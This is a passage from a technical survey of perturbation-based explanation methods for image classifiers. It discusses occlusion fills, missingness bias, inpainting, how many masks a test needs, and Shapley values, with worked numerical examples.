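The graphs seem to offer a simple rule. If one region consists of patches A and B, and another of C and D, the classifier gives the label whenever both A and B, or both C and D, are visible. Shitole and colleagues describe their graphs as a probabilistic version of such a rule. Under the rule, the label survives as long as A and B are visible, whatever else is visible too. This requires the classifier to be monotonic, which they call a reasonable assumption.

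Kelly and Chockler's ladybug photograph, described earlier, is a counterexample to the rule that if some pixels are enough to produce a label, showing more pixels won't change it. ResNet50 labeled the photograph "ladybug" with few pixels visible, "eft" with slightly more, and "ladybug" again with all of them.

One counterexample shows that ResNet50 is not monotonic, but it cannot show how often such reversals happen, and Kelly and Chockler report no rate. Reversals may be more likely when the region is tiny. In a ladybug photograph in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2025), ReX finds a region that covers 0.03% of the picture. That is about 15 pixels if the image measures 224 by 224, so revealing another 10 would change the visible part considerably. A region of ten large patches may be more stable, but that would need testing.

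Scores can also fall without a change of label, as the washbasin's did. MultEX found parts of a peacock photograph that scored higher than the whole image. These cases contradict the idea that adding more of the image never weakens the evidence, but they do not break the rule about labels.

Kelly and Chockler also define a stronger kind of sufficient region, which must keep the label in every one of a set of contexts. If the set includes every combination of the image's other original pixels, this rules out a ladybug region whose label changes to "eft" when some of those pixels are added. A region that meets this stronger definition must overlap every necessary region. Ordinary sufficient regions are guaranteed to do so only if the classifier is monotonic.

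This stronger condition is much harder to check than ordinary sufficiency. For a region of ten patches on a 7 by 7 grid, the other 39 patches can be visible or hidden in about 550 billion combinations. Kelly and Chockler's program approximates the check by testing only the images it produces as it reveals pixels in ranked order. It could therefore accept a region whose label changes when pixels are revealed in a different order.

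## What should replace the hidden pixels?

The fill is also part of the classifier's input, so a single occlusion test cannot show how much of the drop in score comes from losing the hidden content and how much comes from the fill.

Even zero is not a neutral replacement value. A unit in a neural network typically multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and adds a constant called a bias term. If every input is zero, the bias term remains, and the unit can still be active. Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021) point out in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* that an all-zero image can activate ResNet-50 for this reason.

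"Zero" can also mean two different colours. Programs usually subtract the average colour of the training images before passing an image to the network. For ImageNet, that average is a grey with red, green and blue values of about 124, 116 and 104 out of 255. Setting a pixel to zero makes it black if done before the subtraction and this grey if done after. RISE applies its zeros after the subtraction, so they are grey.

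### Plain squares that mislead

A black rectangle can raise the score of the class it covers. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, studied classifiers that label land use in aerial and satellite images. When they covered part of the farmland in one image with a black rectangle, the score for "agricultural land" rose from 0.90 to 0.99. An occlusion map would give this patch 0.90 − 0.99 = −0.09, counting the farmland as evidence against "agricultural land". When they blacked out most of the image, the score was still 0.38.

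Klotz and colleagues suggest two causes: networks give unreliable results on images unlike their training data, and the rectangle left enough farmland visible to support the label. The second cause can explain why the score did not fall, but not why it rose. This single image shows that the problem exists, but not how common it is.

Black is an even stranger choice for satellite images because they often include measurements outside visible light. A value of zero has no physical meaning in a thermal image, and a near-infrared sensor always picks up some radiation, so these sensors would rarely or never produce a patch of zeros.

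Grey squares can mislead in the opposite direction, by making unimportant areas look decisive. Agarwal and Nguyen used a photograph of a freight car that ResNet-50 recognised with a score of 0.832. A grey patch over part of the car lowered the score to 0.391. When they left the car visible and greyed out superpixels in the background, as LIME does, the score fell to 0.003. These scores suggest that the background mattered far more than the car. But when a generative model filled the hidden areas with realistic scenery, the score fell substantially only if the whole car disappeared.

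### What each fill removes, leaves and adds

*Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that hides a concept, such as a smile, and measures the change in a model's output. The method chooses among seven fills: black, white, average grey, noise, blur, blurred noise and a colour shift. The table groups the plain colours together and adds generated content.

| Fill | Removes | Leaves | Adds |
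|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white or grey | colour, texture and inner structure | outline of the hidden area | a flat patch with sharp edges |
| Random noise | colour, texture and inner structure | outline of the hidden area | speckle |
| Blur | texture and fine edges | average colour and coarse shape | a smooth patch, tinted by its surroundings |
| Noise, then blurred | colour, texture and inner structure | outline of the hidden area | a smooth patch without content |
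| Colour shift | original hue | edges, texture, shape and brightness | false colours |
| Generated content | whatever the generator does not rebuild | parts of the object outside the mask | invented scenery or objects |

A plain colour hides little if it resembles what it covers. Tokas and colleagues include white as well as black because a black fill hardly changes dark hair. LIME's standard software has a similar weakness because it fills each superpixel with that superpixel's average colour. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) tried eight rules for choosing a plain colour on a photograph labelled "band-aid", and LIME did not rank the band-aid as the most important superpixel with any of them. They explain that the colour may be too close to the original, or the shape of the superpixel may reveal what it contained.

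Agarwal and Nguyen measured how well four fills remove an object. They outlined the bird in each of 1,000 photographs, filled the outline with each one, and checked how often Inception v3 still identified the species correctly. Its accuracy was 92.3% on the original photographs, 26.4% with blur, 13.3% with grey, 8.9% with generated content and 4.4% with noise.

They conclude that generated content removes the bird more effectively than the common fills, and that blurred or greyed-out birds remain three times as recognisable. The factor of three is right for blur, but it is 1.5 for grey, and noise lowered accuracy more than generated content did. Lower accuracy does not prove that a fill removes more of the bird, because noise may also disturb the network's use of the rest of the photograph. Some correct answers may come from the background even when the bird is completely removed.

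### What survives a blur

In a Gaussian blur, each pixel's average gives less weight to more distant pixels, and the width σ sets how quickly the weights fall. For a smooth pattern of light and dark stripes that repeats every p pixels, the blur multiplies the contrast by

exp(−2π²σ² / p²)

A blur with σ = 10, the value in Fong and Vedaldi's method, leaves stripes that repeat every 20 pixels with less than 1% of their contrast. Stripes that repeat every 50 pixels keep 45%, and those that repeat every 100 pixels keep 82%. In a 224-pixel-wide photograph of a bird, this blur erases the feathers and the rim of the eye but leaves a bird-sized blob of roughly the right colour.

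Tokas and colleagues report that their blur, with σ = 20, similarly destroys fine detail and structure but largely preserves the region's average colour. They also note that the program blurs the whole image before pasting the blurred pixels into the hidden region, so pixels near the region's edge include some content from just outside it.

The colour that survives blurring can change the result of a test. Suppose that covering the robin's orange breast with grey lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.75, while blurring it lowers the score only to 0.88. The breast gets an importance of 0.15 in the first test and 0.02 in the second. If the classifier mainly uses the breast's colour, the blur has left most of the evidence in place, so the second test shows little about whether the breast matters.

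Blur removes less information than a constant colour, but it adds fewer sharp edges. Petsiuk and colleagues remark that a good classifier can often make up for a small blurred region by using its surroundings and the coarse information left inside it, so they use a constant colour when they test a heatmap by removing pixels. When they test it by adding pixels, they start from a blurred image, because an oval region on a plain canvas may look like a balloon.

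Even blurring the entire image may not remove the evidence for a class. Agarwal and Nguyen fully blurred 2,000 correctly classified images with σ = 10, and the average score was still 0.32. In such a case, blur cannot support a sufficiency test with a low threshold. If the fully blurred image scores 0.32, even an empty region counts as sufficient at a threshold of 0.3.

Brunke and colleagues state that σ = 10 brings the score close to zero, and warn that the weaker blurs of some earlier studies, with σ = 3 or 5, can leave it much higher. The average of 0.32 shows that even σ = 10 is not always enough. The actual blur may also be weaker than the stated σ suggests. One study discussed below used σ = 10 but averaged over a window of only 21 pixels, which cuts off much of the Gaussian curve and makes the blur about as weak as an untruncated one with σ between 5 and 6. Instead of relying on such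 settings, an investigator can blur the whole image and check its score, which takes one query.

### Missingness bias

Masking part of an image can push a classifier towards particular wrong answers. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) call this missingness bias in their paper *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They compared ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs.

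A vision transformer allows patches to be hidden without replacement pixels. ViT-S cuts the image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that represents the square's content and position. The later layers accept any number of tokens, so the program can delete the tokens of the hidden squares. ResNet-50 slides its filters across a complete grid of pixels, so Jain and colleagues had to black out the squares instead.

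Blacking out a random half of each photograph shifted ResNet-50's predictions towards a few classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", while ViT-S's predictions remained spread fairly evenly over the classes. ResNet-50's predictions also changed quickly when the least prominent squares were removed first, so the loss of important content is unlikely to be the main reason for the changes.

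ResNet-50 and ViT-S also made different kinds of errors. Jain and colleagues used WordNet, a database of word meanings, to measure how closely each new label was related to the original one. With a quarter of the photograph hidden, ResNet-50's new labels were mostly unrelated to the picture. ViT-S's errors stayed closer to the original label, as when it labelled a flatworm "sea slug".

The bias can affect conclusions about objects that remain fully visible. In another experiment, Jain and colleagues hid the people in 21,634 photographs and checked which other objects the networks still identified. Blacking out the people changed ResNet-50's list of other objects more than deleting the corresponding tokens changed ViT-S's.

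*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) also recommends discarding tokens for this reason. It attributes the bias to the model learning to associate the masking pattern with certain predictions. For a network trained only on complete images, a simpler explanation is the one mentioned earlier, that masked images resemble mazes and puzzles.

Missingness bias makes LIME's results depend heavily on the fill colour. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight fill colours and compared the highest-ranked squares for every pair. For ResNet-50, the lists agreed little more than random lists would. For ViT-S with deleted tokens, there was no colour to change, so the lists agreed perfectly, which does not show that the explanations were right.

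In a second, more informative test, Jain and colleagues compared hiding the squares that LIME ranked highest with hiding random squares. ResNet-50's predictions changed about equally fast either way, so the black squares seemed to matter more than what they covered. Masks from a version of Fong and Vedaldi's method with a black fill did no better. For ViT-S, predictions changed fastest when the hidden squares were those LIME ranked highest for that network.

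Training on masked images can reduce the bias in convolutional networks. Jain and colleagues trained another ResNet-50 on photographs with a random half of the squares blacked out. Its predictions held much longer as squares were removed, and LIME's choices became distinguishable from random ones. But this is a different network, so an explanation of its predictions may not hold for the original. Formby and colleagues' classifier, described earlier, avoids this problem because the version in use was itself trained on masked images.

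Without retraining, blur and very large squares each reduced the bias in ResNet-50 but did not remove it. Other plain colours and noise gave results much like those for black.

Deleting tokens requires control over how the network runs, so it is not a black-box method. A token is also either present or absent, which rules out the partly transparent masks that gradient-based searches use. The remaining tokens keep their positions, so the pattern of gaps can still influence the result. But ViT-S did much better than ResNet-50 even with ordinary black squares, though deleting tokens worked better still. Much of the difference therefore comes from the network itself, and an outside auditor who can only submit images may face less bias when the classifier is a transformer.

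### Filling the gap with generated content

Inpainting uses a generative model to fill a gap with content that fits the rest of the picture. Agarwal and Nguyen added DeepFill-v1, an inpainter from 2018, to the sliding patch, to LIME and to a simplified version of Fong and Vedaldi's method. The simplified version drops the penalties on the mask's area and roughness. It starts with nothing hidden, then uses the gradient to choose two more mask cells to hide at each step, until the score falls to chance.

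They used each heatmap to draw a box around the labelled object and counted how often the box was wrong.

| Method | Usual fill | Error with usual fill | Error with inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | grey | 41.9% | 38.95% |
| LIME | grey | 28.05% | 26.55% |
| Simplified meaningful perturbation | blur | 24.4% | 24.03% |

Inpainting slightly improved all three methods. Fong and Vedaldi's original method had an error of 29.35%, so simplifying the search helped far more than changing the fill. Even with inpainting, the sliding patch did about as well as a box around the entire image, for which the paper gives an error of 38.56% in one place and 39.7% in another. A box that fits the object also doesn't necessarily show what the classifier relies on.

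The evidence on whether inpainting makes explanations more stable is mixed. Agarwal and Nguyen found that LIME's maps varied less between random samples when hidden regions were filled by an inpainter rather than with grey. The advantage appeared mostly in scenes, close-ups and pictures of tiny objects, while grey gave more stable maps for most birds and medium-sized objects. Lindl and colleagues ran LIME ten times on each of 100 images and measured how well the rankings of the top ten superpixels agreed, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). Ordinary LIME scored 0.889, and the version using the DeepFill inpainter scored 0.723. The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because Agarwal and Nguyen compared inpainting with grey, while Lindl and colleagues compared it with the average colour of each superpixel.

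Lindl and colleagues' own method, LILI, uses LaMa, a more recent inpainter than DeepFill. They compared the altered images with real photographs using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images are in a network's internal representation. The distance was 6.7 for LaMa, 30.5 for plain superpixel colours and 56.5 for DeepFill, so by this measure DeepFill's images were less realistic than those with plain patches. Inpainting therefore does not guarantee realistic images, and results from one inpainter may not hold for another.

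A good inpainter can also restore the object that the mask was meant to remove. In one of Lindl and colleagues' photographs, the mask covered three rose hips but left traces of them along its border. LaMa used the traces to rebuild them, so the classifier received almost the original picture. With a larger mask that covered the traces, LaMa painted background instead. In another example, the object was still visible with the original mask, and its score was still high. Enlarging the mask by eight pixels removed the object, and the score dropped sharply.

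It is unclear how far the masks should be enlarged. On a measure that rewards heatmaps for marking a small rectangle with a high score, Lindl and colleagues got their best average by enlarging the masks by three pixels, while enlarging them by eight gave a worse average than not enlarging them at all. These differences were small compared with the variation between images. Enlarged masks also overlap, so the number for one superpixel includes the effect of hiding strips of its neighbours. LILI took about 12 seconds per explanation, and ordinary LIME took about 4.

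Inpainting is harder to use when the test keeps only the object. When Agarwal and Nguyen used DeepFill to fill in everything around a bird, it added feathers and beaks to the background. DeepFill was trained to fill gaps using the surrounding pixels, and here those pixels belonged to the bird. Such a fill could make a keep-only test exaggerate how much the visible region supports the prediction, because it adds more pieces of the object.

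### Removing seals from photographs

In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by generating the new backgrounds separately. They studied a detector that finds harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay, Alaska. A detector draws boxes around objects instead of labelling the whole image. They used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on 44 photographs in which the detector had found seals.

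First, they replaced the seals with ice or water. In 36 of the 44 photographs, the detector no longer found any seals. They conclude that it relies on the seals' shape and not on the scene. The result supports the claim that the detector doesn't rely on the scene, but removing a seal removes its colour and texture along with its shape, so the test cannot show which of these the detector uses.

Next, they cut out the seals and placed them on 15 generated backgrounds, including deserts, offices and cities. This is a keep-only test with 15 realistic fills. The detector missed the seals in only 42 of 660 pictures (6.4%), but on beaches the rate was 31.8%. Testing only the office background would not have revealed this weakness. The detector also marked clouds and studio equipment as seals, so some backgrounds added false evidence.

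Aghakishiyeva and colleagues also tried to replace the seals with boats. The generator produced a plausible boat in only 20 photographs, and the detector marked 10 of these boats as seals. In one case, two similar-looking replacements gave opposite results, with no detection for one and a confidence of 0.45 for the other. They fixed the generator's random seed so that others could repeat the work, but this does not show how much the result depends on the particular picture the generator produced.

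### Choosing a fill

Changing only the fill can move the highlighted area to a different part of the object. Brunke and colleagues made RISE maps for ResNet-50 with black, grey, white, average-colour and blurred fills. For one photograph of a bird, the map highlighted the left wing with one fill and the feet with another. They included only images for which repeated runs gave similar maps, so random sampling probably doesn't explain the difference.

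They conclude that perturbation methods are unreliable and that nobody should use the current ones in practice. Their evidence is too limited to support this, because they present selected examples and don't estimate how often the fill changes the conclusion drawn from a map. The examples do show that a map made with one fill is a poor guide to what a map made with another would highlight.

Two fills can produce different maps that are both correct, because each fill tests something different. Filling the robin's head with grey measures how the score changes when a grey shape covers the head. An inpainter may use the body to paint a new robin's head, and the score then barely changes, even if the classifier relies heavily on heads. That test measures only what the original head contributed beyond what the inpainter could reconstruct from the rest of the bird.

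A realistic fill keeps the image closer to the training data but makes the result depend on what the generator learned about birds, branches and backgrounds. A grey square avoids that dependence but can push the classifier towards "crossword puzzle". The better choice depends on the test. Replacing the whole bird with an empty branch is a natural way to test whether the bird matters, provided that someone checks that it is gone. For testing the head alone, a fill that cannot generate a new head may be more useful, even if it looks unnatural.

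Tokas and colleagues select a fill for each image automatically. They use a vision-language model, which represents images and text in the same numerical form, to find the fill whose effect best matches the concept being hidden. This can hide the concept more thoroughly, but different images may get different fills, and the choice depends on how this second model represents the concept.

A simpler safeguard is to repeat the test with fills that have different weaknesses, such as grey, a strong blur and several generated versions. If hiding a region lowers the score with every fill, the drop is more likely to come from losing the region's content than from any one fill. If the results differ, the investigator should report the result for each fill, because an average would hide the differences.

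## How much can a limited number of masks reveal?

Even with a well-chosen fill, an investigator can try only a small share of the possible masks, called the test's *coverage*. Low coverage barely weakens some conclusions but leaves others unsupported. The difference is easiest to see in an image with few enough patches to try every mask.

### Four patches and sixteen masks

Suppose an image has four patches, a, b, c and d, and the classifier outputs only yes or no for the label under study. Each patch is visible or hidden, so there are 2⁴ = 16 masks. For this image and fill, a classifier produces a list of 16 outputs, one per mask, and there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible lists.

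A test that hides one patch at a time uses five of the masks (the complete image and the four images with one patch missing) and leaves the other 11 untested. Whatever the five answers are, each untested mask could give either yes or no, so 2¹¹ = 2,048 classifiers fit the results.

If all five outputs are yes, every drop is zero and the heatmap is blank. This happens with a classifier that always outputs yes. It also happens with "a or b", which outputs yes when at least one of those two patches is visible, because hiding one leaves the other. "(a and b) or (c and d)", which needs one complete pair, gives a blank map too, because hiding any one patch breaks only one pair. A blank occlusion map is therefore no evidence that the classifier's output doesn't depend on the picture. Covert and colleagues make the same point about groups of correlated features, which can get values near zero when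 removed one at a time, even if they matter a great deal together.

Hiding two patches at a time would separate these three classifiers. The classifier "a or b" outputs no when a and b are both hidden, and "(a and b) or (c and d)" outputs no when a and c are both hidden. The six extra masks reduce the number of classifiers that fit the results from 2,048 to 32. But a 7 by 7 grid has 1,176 pairs to hide. Even then, a photograph with three robins, any one of which is enough for a yes, would still give a blank map.

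### What averaging repairs and what it loses

RISE scores each patch by averaging the classifier's answers over all masks that show that patch. The table lists the exact scores for four classifiers, computed from all 16 masks with yes counted as 1 and no as 0.

| Classifier | Drop when any one patch is hidden | RISE value of a | of b | of c | of d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always yes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
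| a or b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| (a and b) or (c and d) | 0 | 5/8 | 5/8 | 5/8 | 5/8 |
| (a and c) or (b and d) | 0 | 5/8 | 5/8 | 5/8 | 5/8 |

The value 5/8 comes from the eight masks that show a. Four of them also show b, which completes a pair. Of the four that hide b, only one shows both c and d. So five of the eight answers are yes, and the count is the same for every other patch.

Averaging fixes the blank map for "a or b", because some of the 16 masks hide both patches. But it gives the last two classifiers the same map, although one returns yes and the other no when only a and b are visible. More queries can't help, since there are no masks left to try. The 16 outputs distinguish the two classifiers, but averaging them into four numbers removes the distinction. Many stranger classifiers also share this map. Of the 32,768 that return yes for the complete image, 278 give every patch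 exactly 5/8.

A heatmap can therefore omit information for two reasons. The investigator may never have tried the revealing mask, in which case more queries may find it. Or the answer may have been discarded in the summary, and then the investigator needs a different summary, such as a list of the sufficient regions. That list would be {a, b} and {c, d} for one classifier and {a, c} and {b, d} for the other.

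For a related reason, *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues for scoring features in groups. It proves that attributions to individual features cannot represent some very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, while attributions to groups can. Choosing the groups is the harder part in practice, because an image has far more possible groups of patches than individual patches.

### From 16 masks to 2⁴⁹

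The robin photograph has 49 patches, so there are 2⁴⁹ possible masks, or about 5.6 × 10¹⁴. At a thousand queries a second, trying them all would take about 18,000 years. A 14 by 14 grid of patches has about 10⁵⁹ possible masks.

Hiding one patch at a time covers 50 of the 2⁴⁹ masks. The 8,000 masks that Petsiuk and colleagues used for ResNet50 would cover about one in 70 billion if they were simple on/off masks on this grid. Covert and colleagues point out that, without assumptions about the model, computing RISE's averages or LIME's linear fit exactly requires every subset of the features. Methods that remove one feature at a time take little computation because they need only one subset per feature, but their results apply only to those subsets.

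### Why a tiny share can be enough for an average

When masks are chosen at random, the accuracy of an estimate based on them depends mainly on how many are tested, not on how many are possible. Similarly, a poll of a thousand randomly chosen voters is about as accurate in a country of 500 million people as in one of 5 million.

Suppose each patch is visible with probability one half, independently of the others. RISE's estimate for one patch is then

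S ≈ (2/N) · Σ f(I·Mᵢ) · Mᵢ

where Mᵢ is 1 if mask i shows the patch and 0 if it doesn't. Each product lies between 0 and 1, and the standard deviation of such a quantity is at most 1/2. Doubling it gives at most 1, and averaging over N independent masks divides it by √N. The standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is therefore at most

1/√N = 1/√8000 ≈ 0.011

The total number of possible masks doesn't appear in this formula. The same bound holds for the masks with blurred edges that RISE uses, as long as their average value is one half, although the average is then taken over partly dimmed pictures.

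A heatmap can make an error of 0.011 look large. Suppose a classifier gives every masked version of a photograph a score of 0.90, so that no patch matters. RISE divides by the number of masks expected to show a patch, here 4,000, so a patch that happens to be visible in 4,045 masks gets 0.90 × 4,045/4,000 = 0.91. Among 49 patches, the highest value will typically be about 0.92 and the lowest about 0.88. If the program stretches its colours to fit this range, the map will have bright and dark areas even though all patches are equally unimportant. Dividing by the actual count would remove this particular noise and lower the general bound to about 0.008.

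Sampling noise falls slowly. Halving the standard error takes four times as many masks, and a guaranteed error of 0.001 takes a million.

Interactions between many patches cause a different problem. Suppose a classifier recognises an object only when ten particular patches are all visible. A random mask shows all ten with probability 1/2¹⁰ = 1/1,024, so only about 8 of the 8,000 masks lead to recognition, and the whole map depends on them. The ten patches are visible in all eight of these masks, but each irrelevant patch also has a 1 in 256 chance of being visible in all eight. With 39 irrelevant patches, there is a 14% chance that at least one looks exactly as important as the ten that matter.

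If the classifier responds only when fifteen particular patches are all visible, there is a 78% chance that none of the 8,000 masks shows them all. The map is then zero everywhere and identifies none of the fifteen patches. It still satisfies the error bound, because the true value of each of those patches is only 1/16,384.

### Measuring whether a map has settled

An investigator can check for sampling noise by making the map twice with different random masks and comparing the results. *GeoXplain* (Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues, 2026) did this for Aurora, a large neural network that forecasts the weather, using a version of RISE with a mask grid of 18 by 36 cells and a smoothed copy of the weather data as the fill. The average correlation between maps made from independent sets of masks was about 0.06 with 32 masks and about 0.68 with 1,024.

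Both figures fit a simple model in which the pattern stays the same and the noise variance is proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of masks. The correlation between two independent maps is then N/(N + K), where K is a constant. Setting K = 482 to match the result for 1,024 masks gives 0.06 for 32 masks, which matches the measurement. It also predicts about 0.94 for 8,000 masks, though this is an extrapolation from two averages. K depends on the model and the image, because fewer masks are needed to reveal a strong pattern than a faint one, so the value from Aurora can't be assumed to hold for photographs.

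Koprolin and colleagues also report a "self-correlation" that rises from 0.30 to 1.00. This appears to compare each map with the final map from the same run. If so, it must end at 1.00 and gives little evidence of convergence. Their comparison between independent draws is the better test, but it used only two sets of masks and a few forecasts, and they call their checks preliminary. Unlike the original RISE, their version subtracts the average score before weighting the masks, which removes the noise described above for a classifier with a constant score.

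A map can be stable across runs and still mislead. With enough masks, the maps for "(a and b) or (c and d)" agree from one run to the next, but they give every patch the value 5/8, so they don't show which patches are paired. Convergence means only that the estimate is close to the average that RISE defines.

### Claims about every mask

Random sampling can support the claim that the score averages 0.60 when this patch is visible, but it can't prove that no masked version of this photograph gets the label "hawk", because a single exception among all 2⁴⁹ masks would make that claim false.

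Suppose an investigator tries 8,000 random masks and the classifier never labels the image "hawk". If a share p of all masks produced that label, the chance of missing it every time would be (1 − p)⁸⁰⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/8,000, or 0.0375%, which is therefore the 95% upper bound on p. For N random masks that never produce the label, the bound is about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

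At a rate of 0.0375%, about 200 billion of the 5.6 × 10¹⁴ masks would produce "hawk", and the test does not rule this out. To push the bound below a single mask, the investigator would have to draw about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ random masks, three times as many as there are. To be certain that no mask produces "hawk", the investigator would have to try every mask or prove it from the classifier's internal structure.

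These 200 billion exceptions hardly affect the classifier's average behaviour on random masks, but they matter to someone looking for a combination of patches that produces a particular mistake, because a single exception could be that combination.

The bound also applies only to masks drawn in the same way. Switching each of the 49 patches on with probability one half produces images with about 24 or 25 visible patches, and rarely fewer than 14 or more than 35. The chance that even one of 8,000 such masks leaves 40 or more patches visible is about 4%. Random masks therefore provide almost no direct evidence about nearly complete images, which are the closest to what the classifier receives in ordinary use. Hiding one patch at a time tests such images directly and adds only 50 queries to the 8,000.

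Testing a claim about a particular region requires masks chosen for that region. Suppose the claim is that the classifier outputs "robin" whenever ten particular patches are visible. All ten are visible in only about eight of the 8,000 random masks. Even if the label is "robin" in all eight, it could be different in as many as 31% of all possible masks that show the ten patches.

Keeping the ten patches visible in every mask and randomising only the other 39 is much more efficient, because all 8,000 queries then test the claim. The upper bound on the share of exceptions falls from 31% to 0.0375%. Up to about 200 million of the 550 billion combinations could still be exceptions, so the result supports "nearly always" but not "always".

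### Shapley values: averaging over every context

The occlusion drop measures how much a patch adds to the score when all the other patches are visible. The same patch may add much more or much less when some of the others are hidden. Shapley values average a patch's contribution over all possible sets of visible patches. They come from cooperative game theory, where they were designed to divide the proceeds of a joint project among its participants, and here they divide the score among the patches.

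An intuitive way to define them starts with an image made entirely of fill. A program reveals the patches one by one in a random order and records how much the score changes as each patch appears. A patch's Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders. As a formula, for patch i out of d patches,

φᵢ = Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / (d · C(d−1, |S|))

where the sum runs over all sets S of the other patches, |S| is the number of patches in S, and C(d−1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. Each size of set gets the same total weight, 1/d, and sets of equal size share it equally.

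With the robin photograph divided into the head and the rest, the parts can be added in only two orders. The head adds 0.69 to the score if it comes first and 0.10 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.395. The rest adds 0.79 if it comes first and 0.20 if it comes second, so its value is 0.495. The two values add up to 0.89, the difference between the scores for the complete photograph (0.90) and the empty canvas (0.01). Shapley values always add up to this difference. A patch that never changes the score gets zero, and two patches get the same value if they have the same effect whichever other patches are present.

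The occlusion drop is the term in which S contains all the other patches. With 49 patches, it is one of 2⁴⁸ terms, about 280 trillion, but it has a weight of 1/49, or about 2%, because it is the only term with a set of that size. The other 98% of the weight goes to terms in which at least one other patch is hidden too, so Shapley values depend more on the fill than the occlusion drop does.

Exact Shapley values require all 2⁴⁹ scores, so programs estimate them by sampling orders. Each order takes about 50 queries and gives one measurement for every patch, so 8,000 queries allow roughly 160 orders. Suppose that a single patch causes the whole rise of 0.89 in each order, and that it is equally likely to be any of the 49. Each Shapley value is then about 0.018, and the standard error with 160 orders is about 0.010, more than half the value. Using larger patches or more queries would reduce the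 relative error.

KernelSHAP, a widely used program, instead fits a linear formula to randomly masked inputs, much as LIME does. Covert and colleagues list which results such a fit gives when the masks are weighted in different ways. If all masks count equally, the fit gives Banzhaf values, another measure from game theory, which is the average score with the patch visible minus the average score with it hidden. If only the complete image and the images with one missing patch count, the fit gives the occlusion drops. The weights that give Shapley values favour masks that show almost everything or almost nothing.

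Covert and colleagues argue that the Shapley value provides the most complete explanation among the summaries they compare, because it satisfies the most desirable properties. This is a reasonable case for preferring it to a single removal, but the Shapley value is still only one number per patch. In the four-patch example, each patch gets 1/4 under both "(a and b) or (c and d)" and "(a and c) or (b and d)". Each patch also gets 1/4 when the classifier needs all four patches, and when any one patch is enough. RISE separates those last two cases, giving each patch 1/8 in the first and 1 in the second.

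### What the impossibility theorems cover

Some limits remain even if an investigator knows every value exactly. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied whether someone can use attributions (the importance numbers) alone to tell how a small change to an input affects the score. For example, can they tell whether the score rises, falls or stays the same if a pixel becomes slightly brighter?

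The main theorem concerns attribution methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if the numbers it assigns to the features add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for a baseline, such as a black image. It is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the number it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP, which uses Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, have both properties.

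The theorem also needs two conditions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of small changes in question.
- The possible models include ones that behave in any chosen way within that range and follow straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can do this.

Under these conditions, if a rule uses the attributions to choose between any two behaviours within the range, its worst-case probabilities of being right under each behaviour sum to at most 1. A coin toss also achieves a sum of 1.

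The proof uses two models with the same attributions but different local behaviour. Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.8 and the baseline is 0. One model outputs 0.5 at every brightness. The other outputs 0.5 at both 0.8 and 0, but rises steeply around 0.8. Completeness makes the pixel's attribution 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 in both cases. Zero attribution is therefore consistent with both a model that ignores the pixel and one that is highly sensitive to it.

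SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy the theorem's two requirements, and the theorem shows limits on what can be inferred from their attributions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* misdescribes it as a proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

Occlusion is not complete, so the theorem as stated does not cover it. In the two-region robin photograph, the occlusion drops are 0.10 for the head and 0.20 for the rest, which add up to 0.30 instead of 0.89.

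The proof still applies to occlusion, although Bilodeau and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. Their example models are sums of single-feature functions. In such a model, replacing a pixel with a fixed fill changes the output by the difference between that pixel's function at its current value and at the fill value. This difference equals the pixel's attribution under any complete and linear method that uses the fill as the baseline. The two models above therefore have identical occlusion maps too, so an occlusion map alone is not enough to determine how the classifier reacts to small changes in a pixel.

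The drop correctly measures the effect of the change the investigator made, which was to replace the patch with the fill. It was never meant to measure the effect of other changes, such as making the patch slightly brighter, and it is a mistake to use it that way. This limits the theorem's importance for occlusion.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested attribution methods on small convolutional networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used each method to predict whether brightening a pixel would raise the network's output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that pixel. SHAP, Integrated Gradients, plain gradients and LIME all did about as well as guessing. These results are weak evidence about tests that hide whole patches, because they apply to single pixels, whose effects are tiny, and the version of LIME tested added slight noise to the image instead of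 hiding superpixels.

According to the paper, nobody has established mathematically when methods that search for or average over masks are reliable. These include the methods of Fong and Vedaldi, Petsiuk and colleagues, and Shitole and colleagues.

### When a few masks can be enough

The 2,048 classifiers in the four-patch example include absurd ones because the example allows arbitrary lists of answers. Real networks are more constrained, and knowing how they behave can make each query much more informative.

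If revealing more of the image can never turn a yes into a no, five yes answers leave 114 possible classifiers instead of 2,048. If the answer is instead yes for the complete image and no whenever one patch is hidden, the only remaining classifier is the one that needs all four patches. The condition also reduces the 278 classifiers that give every patch an average of 5/8 to three, one for each way of dividing the patches into two pairs. But ResNet50 violated this monotonic condition on the ladybug photograph, so an investigator cannot simply assume it.

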